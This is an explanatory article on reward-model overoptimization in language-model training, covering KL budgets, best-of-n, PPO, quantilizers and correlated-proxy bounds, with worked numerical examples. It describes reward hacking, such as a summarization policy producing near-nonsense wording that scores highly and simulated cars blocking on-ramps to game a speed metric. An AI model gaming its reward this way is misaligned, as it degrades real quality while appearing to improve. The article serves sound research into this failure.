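# Reward-model overoptimization and whether the best KL budget depends on the quality of the proxy

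## Reward models, KL divergence and two reasons to limit optimization

Reward-model overoptimization is a failure that appears when developers train a language model to score highly on a reward model, a learned measure of quality that imitates human judgement. Training for higher scores usually improves the language model's responses at first, but past some point the scores keep rising while the responses get worse. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

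The usual safeguard is to limit how far the language model may move from its starting point, as measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) call such a limit the "consensus recipe" in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. There is much less agreement about what should determine the size of the limit.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Much of what people want from a language model has no single correct answer to check against. Researchers often graded machine-written summaries with ROUGE, an automatic metric that is only a rough proxy for their quality. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early example of a way around this problem, instead collected a large set of human comparisons and trained a model to optimize for what people preferred.

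A reward model turns comparisons like these into a number. It is typically a language model whose word-predicting output layer has made way for one that produces a single score, r(x, y), for a response y to a prompt x. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)]))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point gap gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a three-point gap gives it a 95% chance. Training adjusts the reward model's weights until the formula assigns high probability to the choices annotators made. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores, so experimenters can shift every score by the same amount to make the starting model's average zero.

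The resulting reward model is an approximation because the comparisons are limited in number and people disagree about them. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, put typical agreement between human annotators at 60–75%.

In this literature, a policy is a language model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. The base policy is the model before optimization, usually after some training on example responses. The proxy reward is the learned reward model's score, which the optimizer raises. The gold reward is a separate score that an experimenter treats as the truth to check whether the responses are really improving.

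Ideally people would supply the gold reward, but measuring it at many points in many training runs takes far too many human labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxies, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They could then optimize against a proxy and measure the gold score at any point. The drawback is that the gold score in such an experiment comes from a neural network rather than from people.

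### KL divergence, with three responses

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For a new policy π and a base policy π₀ it is

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) log [π(y) / π₀(y)]

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the new policy, of the logarithm of each response's new probability divided by its old one. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses.

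| Response | Base policy | New policy | log(new / base) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.916 | −0.183 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.916 | 0.458 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | | 0.275 nats |

A policy that always gives C has a KL divergence of log(1/0.2) = 1.61 nats, the largest possible in this example. A policy that always gives A has a divergence of only 0.69 nats, because A was already common. KL divergence doesn't depend on the quality of the answers, so it is the same whether C is a brilliant answer or a bad one that fools the reward model.

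Real responses are hundreds of words long and each has a tiny probability, so the values can be much larger. Experimenters report the average over many prompts.

### Three optimizers

Best-of-n is the simplest method. The base policy writes n responses, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one goes to the user. The model's weights don't change, but the procedure as a whole behaves like a new policy. If A, B and C have proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and n = 2, the result is A when both draws are A (probability 0.25), C when at least one draw is C (0.36), and B otherwise (0.39).

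Reinforcement learning changes the policy's weights. The standard algorithm in these experiments is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO adjusts the weights in small steps to make high-scoring responses more probable. Coste and colleagues ran 3,000 of these steps. Developers often subtract a penalty from each score, λ log [π(y) / π₀(y)], which averages out to λ times the KL divergence from the base policy. PPO also has a built-in restraint that is easy to confuse with this penalty. As Gao and colleagues point out, the built-in restraint is measured against a recent version of the policy, so it mainly controls how fast the policy changes, though it also slows the drift from the base policy.

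PPO reaches a far higher KL divergence than best-of-n. In experiments by Coste and colleagues, most PPO runs stayed under 150 nats, while the best-of-n runs stopped at 8.4 nats.

Exponential tilting multiplies each response's base probability by exp(proxy reward / λ), then rescales the results so that they sum to one. With λ = 1, the three responses end up with probabilities of about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, which is 0.32 nats from the base policy. With λ = 0.5, they end up at 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80, or 0.92 nats. The tilted policy exactly maximizes expected proxy reward minus λ times KL, an optimum that PPO with a KL penalty is used to seek by trial and error. Summing over every possible text is infeasible, so Aouad and colleagues approximate the tilted policy by drawing 8,192 responses per prompt and reweighting them.

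### The best-of-n formula is an upper bound

Experimenters rarely measure the KL divergence of best-of-n. They calculate it:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 3.2 nats for n = 64, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10.0 for n = 60,000, the largest n that Gao and colleagues tried. Once n is large, each additional nat requires about 2.7 times as many responses.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound, though papers had treated it as exact for years. Their counterexample has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Even if best-of-n picks the better one every time, its divergence from the base policy is only log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. In the three-response example, the true divergence at n = 2 is 0.14 nats but the formula gives 0.19,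 and by n = 13 the formula exceeds the maximum possible divergence of 1.61 nats.

The error comes from drawing the same response more than once. Beirami and colleagues show that if no response has a probability above δ, the formula overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. The formula is close to exact for long open-ended answers, where δ is tiny, but far too high for yes-or-no questions. Recent papers therefore treat it as an upper bound. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, give the divergence at n = 256 as "at most" the formula's value, about 4.5 nats, and *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses the formula as a bound in a proof.

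### A budget or a price

There are two ways to limit KL. Under a hard budget K, the optimizer maximizes proxy reward while staying within K nats of the base policy. A penalty subtracts λ from the reward for every nat of KL, with no fixed maximum on KL.

A budget and a penalty are closely related. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) starts from an agent with an upper limit K and converts the limit into a penalty using a Lagrange multiplier, the standard method. In the three-response example, a budget of 0.32 nats gives the same policy as a penalty of λ = 1, and a budget of 0.92 nats gives the same policy as λ = 0.5.

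The conversion depends on the reward model, though. Doubling all the proxy rewards while leaving λ at 1 raises the tilted policy's KL divergence from 0.32 to 0.92 nats. Reward models trained on different data may use different scales, so two runs with the same λ can finish at quite different distances from the base policy. Fixing λ while varying the proxy therefore does not fix the KL budget.

### What the curve looks like

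Gao and colleagues plotted the proxy and gold rewards against KL divergence, with the horizontal axis on a square-root scale. Both rewards start at zero at the base policy. The proxy reward keeps climbing, while the gold reward climbs less steeply, peaks and then falls. The divergence at the gold reward's maximum is the peak KL, K*, and the gold reward there is the peak height. Optimization past K* is overoptimization, because it still raises the proxy reward but makes the responses worse. The pattern was regular enough for the researchers to fit each curve with just two coefficients.

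Gold reward does not always decline sharply. Wang and colleagues trained policies by reinforcement learning with a small KL penalty (λ = 0.005) and found that the gold reward levelled off instead of collapsing. By the end of training, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. They attribute the plateau to the penalty, which is plausible because the gold reward fell further from its peak when they reduced the penalty to 0.001. However, this was a single exploratory run and the fall was small, at 0.067 standard deviations.

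### Two reasons to stop

The obvious reason to limit optimization, the proxy-reliability rationale, is that the proxy is only trustworthy near the base policy. A reward model learns from a finite set of compared responses, and in the experiments of Gao and colleagues those came from the policy before optimization. Its scores therefore have some basis for the kind of text that the base policy tends to write. Optimization moves the policy away from that text and towards whatever scores highest, including responses that score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them. A KL limit keeps the policy in the region where the scores are informative. This rationale would give no reason for a limit if the proxy were perfect.

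Beirami and colleagues mention another benefit: a policy close to the base policy keeps most of the base policy's abilities. This is arguably the same reason, because optimization would not favor losing those abilities if the proxy penalized their loss.

The other reason comes from decision theory and applies even if the agent knows exactly what it wants. Ortega and Braun (2012), in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, begin with an antelope fleeing a predator, which would be caught before it could consider every path. They model a decision as a shift from prior habits to a final choice, and they penalize the shift in proportion to its KL divergence. The choice ranges from habit, when the agent has no resources, to the best option, when its resources are unlimited. The agent need not weigh the penalty itself. In *An Adversarial Interpretation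 of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2014), it tries to do its best and runs out of resources, which looks like a deliberate trade-off to an outside observer.

The computation needed for best-of-n rises steeply with KL divergence. Coste and colleagues stopped at n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, because their computing power was limited. Generating and scoring that many responses for each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on A100 GPUs. At the same rate, reaching 9.4 nats would take roughly 1,900 hours.

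The best KL budget could depend on the quality of the proxy or on how scarce computation is. The formula alone can't show which, because both rationales lead to the same objective, expected reward minus λ times KL, with the same solution, exponential tilting. In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) say that this objective also captures uncertainty from a lack of evidence, which is much closer to the worry about proxies. Separating the two explanations requires varying either the proxy or the scarcity of computation and seeing whether the best budget changes.

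### Notation

In this literature, β can mean a KL penalty, the inverse of that penalty, the noise in the labels or a coefficient fitted to a curve, and Aouad and colleagues use it for two of these in one paper. From here on, K is the KL budget in nats, K* is the peak KL and λ is the penalty per nat. The letters α and β stand only for the gain and loss coefficients, respectively, that Gao and colleagues fitted.

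| Work | Its symbol | What it means there | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | α, β | fitted coefficients of the gold-reward curve | α, β |
| Beirami and colleagues | β | penalty per nat | λ |
| Wang and colleagues | β | penalty per nat | λ |
| Coste and colleagues | β | penalty per nat | λ |
| Coste and colleagues | λ | weight on disagreement among several reward models | none |
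| Aouad and colleagues | β | noise in the preference labels | none |
| Aouad and colleagues | β | inverse temperature | 1/λ |
| Ortega and Braun | β | the agent's resources | 1/λ |
| *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* | α | the agent's resources | 1/λ |

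## What each reason predicts about the best KL budget

The two reasons for limiting KL, the proxy's reliability and the computation required, lead to the same objective, so distinguishing them requires comparing their predictions. Both predict that the best KL budget is larger for a better proxy. Their predictions differ more on whether gold reward ever falls and on what, besides the proxy, changes the best budget.

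### Computation as the scarce resource

Ortega and Braun derive the KL penalty from assumptions about the cost of narrowing down a choice. An agent starts with a range of options and narrows it to a part that holds a fraction p of the original probability. They assume that the cost depends only on p, that a smaller p costs more, and that narrowing in two stages costs the same as doing it in one. Only a logarithm fits:

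cost = −λ log p

Ortega and colleagues explain the formula as a search. If the target has probability p, an agent that draws options at random until one lands in it needs 1/p draws on average, and the penalty is λ times the logarithm of that number. A target with 1% of the probability takes 100 draws on average and has a penalty of 4.6λ. A target with 0.01% takes 10,000 draws and has a penalty of 9.2λ. The penalty only doubles between these two targets, but a real GPU bill would be 100 times larger because it grows in proportion to the number of draws.

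An agent usually ends up with a spread of probabilities over its options instead of a single target. The cost of moving from the base policy π₀ to a new policy π is then λ times the KL divergence, and the agent's behavior maximizes

F(π) = Σ π(y) U(y) − λ KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here U(y) is the utility of option y, meaning what the agent really wants and not a proxy for it. The expression goes by the name of free energy, after a similar quantity in physics. The policy that maximizes it is

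π(y) = π₀(y) exp(U(y)/λ) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) exp(U(y)/λ)

This "softmax" solution is exponential tilting, with utility in place of proxy reward. The agent's expected utility under it, minus the penalty for computation, is λ log Z.

Ortega and colleagues argue that the agent can't work out this trade-off for itself. If it tries to maximize utility minus a penalty for thinking, it has a new optimization problem, typically harder than the original. Solving that problem also takes thinking, and penalizing the extra thinking creates a third problem, and so on forever. Their agent therefore pursues U until it runs out of resources.

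They also give a procedure that produces the right behavior without calculating KL. The agent draws an option from the base policy and accepts it with probability exp((U(y) − U_max)/λ), where U_max is the highest utility available. If it rejects the option, it draws again. The first option it accepts follows the tilted distribution exactly. For the three responses in the previous section, the procedure needs 2.6 draws on average at λ = 1 and 4.0 at λ = 0.5.

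An example from Ortega and Braun shows how computation alone can produce a best stopping point. An agent draws numbered balls from an urn, puts each one back, and keeps the highest number it has seen. The numbers run from 1 to 10, with high ones rare, and each draw subtracts 0.02 from the agent's payoff. The agent does best by stopping after about 35 draws. It values the numbers themselves, so no proxy is involved. The expected highest number never falls with more draws, but eventually another draw raises it by less than 0.02.

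### The same objective as a game

In *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Daniel Lee prove that the free-energy objective is equivalent to a game against an imaginary adversary. The agent chooses a policy π. The adversary then subtracts an amount s(y) from the reward r(y) of each response, but pays a penalty that grows exponentially with s(y). The agent wants to maximize, and the adversary to minimize,

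Σ π(y) [r(y) − s(y)] + Σ π₀(y) exp(s(y)/λ)

Subtracting slightly more from a response hurts the agent in proportion to π(y), the response's probability under the new policy. The adversary's penalty rises in proportion to π₀(y), the probability under the base policy. The adversary should therefore keep subtracting until the extra harm equals the extra penalty, which happens at

s(y) = λ log [π(y) / π₀(y)] + λ log λ

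Substituting this into the game gives expected reward minus λ times KL, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the policy. The agent's best policy in the game is therefore the tilted policy.

With λ = 1 the constant λ log λ vanishes, and the three responses come out as follows.

| Response | Reward | Base probability | Tilted probability | Adversary subtracts | Reward left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
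| A | 0 | 0.5 | 0.18 | −1.03 | 1.03 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.29 | −0.03 | 1.03 |
| C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 1.03 |

A negative subtraction means the adversary adds reward. All three responses are left with the same reward, which is true of the solution in general. If one response had more reward left than the others, the agent would gain by choosing it more often, and the adversary would then subtract more from it. An agent that always gives C loses 1.61 to the adversary and keeps 0.39, less than the 0.70 it would get from the base policy.

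The adversary behaves a lot like an unreliable proxy, because it subtracts the most reward from responses that the new policy favors and the base policy rarely produced, which is where a reward model's scores are most likely to be inflated. An agent with unlimited computation that doesn't trust its rewards would therefore maximize the same expression as an agent that knows its rewards perfectly but has little time to compute. The game doesn't provide a way to choose λ, because λ only sets how easily the adversary can subtract reward, and the game includes no measurement of the reward model's accuracy.

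Ortega and colleagues similarly use the formula λ log Z in two ways. With a negative λ, it gives the value of a gamble to someone who distrusts the stated odds. A bet that pays $100 or nothing with equal probability is worth $50 on average, but only about $28 under the formula at λ = −50. They connect this to an experiment in which people preferred to bet on a box with a known mix of black and white balls over one with an unknown mix, whichever color won.

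### Limits that come from the proxy

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, proposed an early limit of this type, called a quantilizer. It ranks a base policy's actions by proxy reward and picks at random from the top fraction q, instead of always picking the best. MIRI's announcement of her work, *New paper* (2015), illustrates the need for such a limit with an agent that must make money on the stock market and has no reason to avoid causing a crash.

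A quantilizer with q = 1% makes no action more than 100 times as likely as it is under the base policy. If the base policy causes an average of 0.001 units of harm that the proxy misses, the quantilizer causes an average of at most 0.1. Its KL divergence from the base policy is log(1/q), or 4.6 nats. Someone who knows the base policy's average harm can therefore calculate a KL budget by dividing the most harm they will accept by that average and taking the logarithm. This budget doesn't depend on the price of computation. It also doesn't depend on the quality of the proxy, because the calculation assumes that the proxy could be wrong in the worst possible places.

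In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) include the quality of the proxy in the calculation. They call a reward function a correlated proxy if it has a positive correlation ρ (which they write as r) with gold reward across the base policy's behavior. In one of their examples, a traffic simulator, average speed stands in for short commutes. The correlation holds for ordinary human driving. When they optimized for average speed, the self-driving cars blocked the highway on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while the cars on the ramps never moved.

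Their main theorem gives a lower bound on the improvement in gold reward:

gold gain / σ_gold ≥ (1/ρ) × [proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − ρ²) χ²)]

Both gains are relative to the base policy, and each σ is a standard deviation under the base policy. χ² is the chi-squared divergence, which is the average of π(y)/π₀(y) − 1 over responses from the new policy. It weights large increases in probability much more heavily than KL does.

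The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. Subtracting ρ times the rescaled gold reward from the rescaled proxy leaves the part of the proxy that is uncorrelated with gold reward. This leftover has variance 1 − ρ². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a change of policy can move the average of any quantity by at most its standard deviation times √χ². So at most √((1 − ρ²) χ²) of the proxy gain can come from the leftover, and the rest must come from gold reward.

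In the three-response example, tilting at λ = 1 raises the proxy by 0.83 standard deviations, and √χ² is 0.86. With ρ = 0.8, gold reward is guaranteed to improve by at least 0.39 standard deviations. With ρ = 0.4, the guaranteed improvement falls to 0.10, and with ρ = 0.2 the bound is negative, so no improvement is guaranteed.

Multiplying the bound through by ρσ_proxy gives an objective equal to proxy reward minus a penalty of σ_proxy √(1 − ρ²) per unit of √χ². This penalty per unit is 0.92 proxy standard deviations at ρ = 0.4, 0.6 at ρ = 0.8, and zero for a perfect proxy. A penalty on computation, by contrast, would remain even with a perfect proxy.

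A worse proxy can't guarantee a larger gain, despite the factor 1/ρ in front of the bound. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the guarantee can't exceed √χ² times (1 − √(1 − ρ²))/ρ, and this multiplier falls from 0.5 at ρ = 0.8 to 0.21 at ρ = 0.4. (They describe the bound as decreasing in the correlation, but their formula for this cap increases with it.) They also construct cases in which a better policy exists but the bound never rises above zero, so improvement may be possible even when the bound doesn't guarantee it.

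### A better proxy earns a larger budget under both accounts

A simple case makes it possible to compare the two accounts directly. Suppose that proxy and gold rewards follow a joint Gaussian distribution under the base policy, with correlation ρ, and that gold reward has standard deviation σ. Tilting moves the average proxy reward up without changing its spread. A move of √(2K) standard deviations uses exactly K nats. Gold reward follows the proxy at a rate of ρσ per standard deviation, so

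gold gain = ρσ √(2K)

Now suppose that computation has a price of c per nat, in units of gold reward. (This is a fact about the world, unlike λ, which a developer can set freely.) The net gain is ρσ√(2K) − cK. It is largest when one more nat adds exactly c to gold reward, which happens at

best K = ρ²σ² / (2c²)

With σ = 1 and c = 0.2, the best budget is 8 nats at ρ = 0.8 and 2 nats at ρ = 0.4.

| K (nats) | Gold gain, ρ = 0.8 | Net gain, ρ = 0.8 | Gold gain, ρ = 0.4 | Net gain, ρ = 0.4 |
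|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 8 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| 18 | 4.8 | 1.2 | 2.4 | −1.2 |

Doubling the correlation quadruples the best budget, entirely because the choice of budget weighs gold reward against computation. A better proxy yields more gold reward per nat, which justifies the computation needed for more nats. The values in both gold-gain columns increase from top to bottom, so this example shows no overoptimization.

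The factor of four assumes a fixed penalty per nat. If a developer uses best-of-n with a fixed penalty per draw instead, halving ρ cuts the best number of draws by a little less than half. This still lowers the budget, but by less than 0.7 nats, which could be hard to see in a noisy experiment.

The bound from Laidlaw and colleagues also favors a larger budget for a better proxy. In the Gaussian example, χ² equals exp(2K) − 1, so one can find the tilted policy with the largest guaranteed gain.

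| Correlation ρ | Best budget at a computing price of c = 0.2 | Budget with the largest guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 nats | 0.06 nats |
| 0.8 | 8 nats | 0.35 nats |
| 1 | 12.5 nats | no limit |

The guaranteed budgets are tiny because the bound has to hold for every pair of rewards with the given correlation, including pairs that are much worse behaved than a Gaussian pair. They are not meant as practical advice. Both columns increase with ρ, so an experimenter who finds that better reward models go with larger budgets learns almost nothing about why the budget is limited. The two reasons predict different patterns only when the proxy is perfect or when c changes. Halving c raises the budgets in the middle column to 8, 32 and 50 nats and leaves the right-hand column unchanged.

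### Gaussian noise never makes gold reward fall

The Gaussian example has no peak in gold reward even though the proxy at ρ = 0.4 is terrible. Gao and colleagues prove a formula that explains why. They consider a proxy that equals gold reward X plus independent noise Z. If both are normally distributed, the average gold reward among responses with a proxy reward of x is

E[X | proxy = x] = E[X] + (x − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

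This is an ordinary regression line. Its slope is the covariance between gold and proxy reward divided by the variance of the proxy. If gold reward has a variance of 1, noise with a variance of 0.5625 gives a correlation of 0.8 and a slope of 0.64. Noise with a variance of 5.25 gives a correlation of 0.4 and a slope of 0.16. A response that scores 3 points above average on the proxy has an expected gold reward 1.92 points above average in the first case and 0.48 points above average in the second.

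The slope is always positive, however large the noise, so gold reward rises with proxy reward. It rises more slowly because selecting for high proxy reward partly selects for lucky noise. Gao and colleagues show that the formula also holds approximately for noise of any shape that stays within narrow limits, provided that gold reward is normally distributed.

Gold reward did fall in their experiments, so something other than well-behaved noise must have caused the drop. They mainly suspect the reward model's errors on unfamiliar text. In their illustration, longer answers are always better in the training data, so the reward model learns to favor length. Past some point, extra length stops helping, but the reward model keeps rewarding it.

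A small change to the Gaussian example produces this sort of peak. Suppose the proxy's errors grow as the policy moves away from the base policy, and reduce gold reward by b per nat. Gold reward is then ρσ√(2K) − bK, which peaks at K* = ρ²σ²/(2b²). The algebra is the same as before with b in place of c, so the two accounts can produce curves of the same shape. But b is a loss in response quality, so it lowers gold reward itself, before we subtract the cost of computation. If both losses are present, the best budget is ρ²σ²/(2(b + c)²). With σ = 1, ρ = 0.8 and b = c = 0.2, gold reward peaks at 8 nats, but a developer who also counts the cost of computation should stop at 2.

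Heavy-tailed noise can also produce a peak in gold reward, because very large errors, though rare, are common enough to account for most of the highest proxy scores. But noise that is independent of gold reward cannot push gold reward below the base policy's level under best-of-n or exponential tilting. Both methods favor higher proxy scores, and for any given error, a higher proxy score means a higher gold reward.

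This makes the size of the fall informative. Laidlaw and colleagues reserve the term reward hacking for policies that end up worse than the base policy, a stricter standard than being past K*. In their language-model experiment, where a large reward model again supplied the gold reward, optimizing with no penalty lowered the median gold reward over five runs from 16.37 to 9.16. They used PPO, which can do more than reweight responses by their scores, so the argument about independent noise doesn't strictly apply. Still, it would be hard to attribute so large a drop to independent noise. Compute use can't explain it either, because the gold reward included no deduction for compute.

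### A calibrated proxy would need no reliability penalty

Suppose the proxy reward for each response were the posterior mean of its gold reward, which is the average of the gold reward's possible values, weighted by their probability given all the evidence. Any policy's expected gold reward would then equal its expected proxy reward, since both are averages over the policy's responses. The policy with the highest expected proxy reward would also have the highest expected gold reward, and a KL penalty could only lower the expected gold reward. A developer might still want a penalty to avoid rare disasters rather than to maximize the average.

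This works because a posterior mean already discounts unreliable scores, which the penalty would otherwise have to do. If there is little evidence about an unusual response, its posterior mean stays close to the estimate one would make without a score, however high the raw score is. In the Gaussian case, taking the posterior mean amounts to multiplying the proxy by the slope of the regression line.

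A penalty on computation would still affect the best budget, and calibration would help to set that budget correctly. With c = 0.2, a developer who took a raw proxy with a standard deviation of 1 at face value would choose 12.5 nats whatever the value of ρ. At ρ = 0.4, that budget yields 2.0 units of gold reward but incurs a computation penalty of 2.5, so not optimizing at all would have been better. The calibrated proxy has a standard deviation of ρσ, and maximizing it minus the computation penalty gives the correct budget of 2 nats.

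However, the proxy must be calibrated for every response the optimizer might find, including ones the base policy almost never writes, which is a much stronger requirement than calibration on average. After their experiments, Gao and colleagues rescaled each proxy's scores to match the gold model's confidence on held-out comparisons. Rescaling doesn't change which response has the highest score, so best-of-n picks the same responses and gold reward falls just as before.

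### Tests that could separate the two reasons

If gold reward falls as KL increases, even before subtracting a penalty for compute, that is evidence that compute isn't the only reason to limit KL. Finding no fall is weaker evidence that compute is the only reason, because a proxy with Gaussian noise wouldn't cause a fall either. If gold reward does peak, the next step is to test what changes the KL at which it peaks.

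Changing the size of the policy is a less clean test than changing the price of computation, because a larger policy not only costs more to run but also writes different text, which might expose different errors in the proxy. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and the two reached their highest gold rewards at almost the same KL divergence.

| Test | Prediction if computation is the only reason | Prediction if the proxy gets worse away from the base policy |
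|---|---|---|
| Plot gold reward against KL without subtracting computing costs | It rises or levels off | It rises, peaks and falls |
| Change only the proxy | The best budget moves, but gold reward still has no peak | K* moves |
| Change only the price of computation | The best budget moves | K* stays put |
| Change only the policy's size | The best budget shrinks for a larger policy, because each response costs more | K* stays put, unless the new policy's text exposes different errors |

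## Measuring the gold-reward curve and finding its peak

The most direct test is to plot quality against KL divergence and see whether the curve eventually falls. Researchers have measured quality with human judges and, more often, with a large reward model in their place.

### A curve rated by people

OpenAI researchers ran an early version of this test in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using PPO against a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, and varied the KL penalty to get policies at different distances from the base policy. Penalties of λ = 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05 produced policies 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats from the base policy, and the experiment also included a policy at 250 nats.

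Labelers compared each policy's summaries with those Reddit users had written for their own posts. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the labelers' ratings fell below the reward model's predictions, and eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with the labelers' preferences.

The summaries at 250 nats are barely English. For a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, the policy's summary begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ends with "pls". Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a long job search also contain "stubbornly postponees". The policy had evidently learned wording that the reward model scored highly whatever the post was about. A shortage of computing power can't explain this, because the summaries themselves are bad.

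In the same project, the researchers used best-of-n, with n as high as 2,048 (6.6 nats), to optimize for ROUGE and for three of their reward models. Labelers' ratings peaked earlier, and at a much lower level, under ROUGE, the worse proxy. ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from the supervised base models, but only about 50% of the time on summaries from a policy trained on human feedback. Those summaries had not been optimized for ROUGE, so it lost the little information it had about quality just because the text had changed, as one would expect from the proxy-reliability rationale.

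The researchers included a KL penalty to keep the policy exploring instead of settling on a single kind of answer, and to stop it from producing text too different from the reward model's training data.

### The synthetic experiment

Gao and colleagues replaced the labelers with their 6-billion-parameter gold model. It came from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained language models to follow written instructions, and the prompts were similar instructions. The main policy had 1.2 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers used 90,000 of these to train the proxies and the rest to test them.

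The researchers always labeled the response with the higher gold-model score as preferred, so the labels had none of the random disagreement that human labels have. They trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, along with two smaller ones, but excluded the smaller two because these did little better than chance. They optimized against the rest with best-of-n and with PPO, which had no KL penalty.

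After the experiments, the researchers shifted the scores to make the base policy's average zero, and divided the gold scores by their standard deviation. A gold reward of 0.5 is therefore half a standard deviation above the base policy's average. These adjustments, like the rescaling of the proxies in the previous section, don't affect the KL divergence at which gold reward peaks.

Best-of-n needs a gold score at many values of n. Drawing new responses for each n would be wasteful, and repeatedly picking n responses at random from a stored pool gives noisy results. The researchers instead used a formula that averages over every possible choice of n responses from the pool. It starts by sorting the N stored responses from the lowest proxy reward to the highest. The response in position i wins if the other n − 1 responses all come from the i − 1 below it. Its probability of winning is therefore

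w(i) = C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Multiplying each response's gold reward by w(i) and adding up the results gives the estimate for best-of-n.

Suppose there are four stored responses whose gold rewards, in order of proxy reward, are 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4.

| n | Probability that each response wins | Estimated gold reward |
|---|---|---|
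| 1 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0, 1/6, 2/6, 3/6 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1/4, 3/4 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.40 |

Gold reward rises and then falls even in this tiny pool, because the response with the highest proxy reward doesn't have the highest gold reward. The last row depends on a single response, so the estimates are noisiest at the largest n, where any fall in gold reward would appear. Experimenters therefore have to average over many prompts.

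### Two formulas and their peaks

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward R against d = √K, because KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change to the policy. In the Gaussian example from the previous section, raising the average proxy reward by one standard deviation takes 0.5 nats and raising it by two takes 2 nats, so doubling the change doubles d. They fitted these formulas:

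Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Each method has its own α and β. The gain coefficient α controls how steeply gold reward rises, and the loss coefficient β controls how soon and how sharply it falls. The researchers found the formulas by fitting various curves to their data rather than deriving them from a theory.

The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, which gives

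d* = α / (2β), K* = α² / (4β²), peak height = α² / (4β)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, which gives

d* = exp(α/β − 1), K* = exp(2α/β − 2), peak height = βd*

In the paper by Gao and colleagues, the caption to the chart of predicted maximum scores for best-of-n mistakenly gives the formula α/(2β), which is the location of the peak. The maximum score is α²/(4β).

The coefficients below are made up for illustration.

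| Method | α | β | Peak KL (nats) | Peak height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.6 | 0.15 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Best-of-n | 0.6 | 0.10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.6 | 0.20 | 55 | 1.48 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.6 | 0.18 | 106 | 1.86 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.6 | 0.15 | 403 | 3.01 |

For best-of-n, the first row corresponds to about 150 responses per prompt and the second to about 22,000. For reinforcement learning, K* is very sensitive to the coefficients. Lowering β by 10%, from 0.20 to 0.18, nearly doubles K*. If the training run never reached the peak, small errors in the fit could therefore lead to large errors in the estimate of where it is.

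The gold-reward curve is quite flat near its peak. This may make the peak hard to locate exactly, but a developer who misses it by a factor of two loses little gold reward. Under the best-of-n formula, stopping at half of K* gives 91% of the peak height, and going to twice K* gives 83%. For reinforcement learning, the figures are 95% and 92%. Gold reward doesn't fall back to the base policy's level until 4 times K* for best-of-n and 7.4 times K* for reinforcement learning.

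Aouad and colleagues have since given a theoretical reason for the square-root rise. They prove that if gold rewards are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, no policy within K nats of the base policy can raise the average gold reward by more than σ√(2K), however good the proxy is. Gao and colleagues set σ to 1, so α for best-of-n couldn't exceed about 1.41 if their gold scores were roughly Gaussian. The bound doesn't explain why gold reward would fall.

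### An advance prediction

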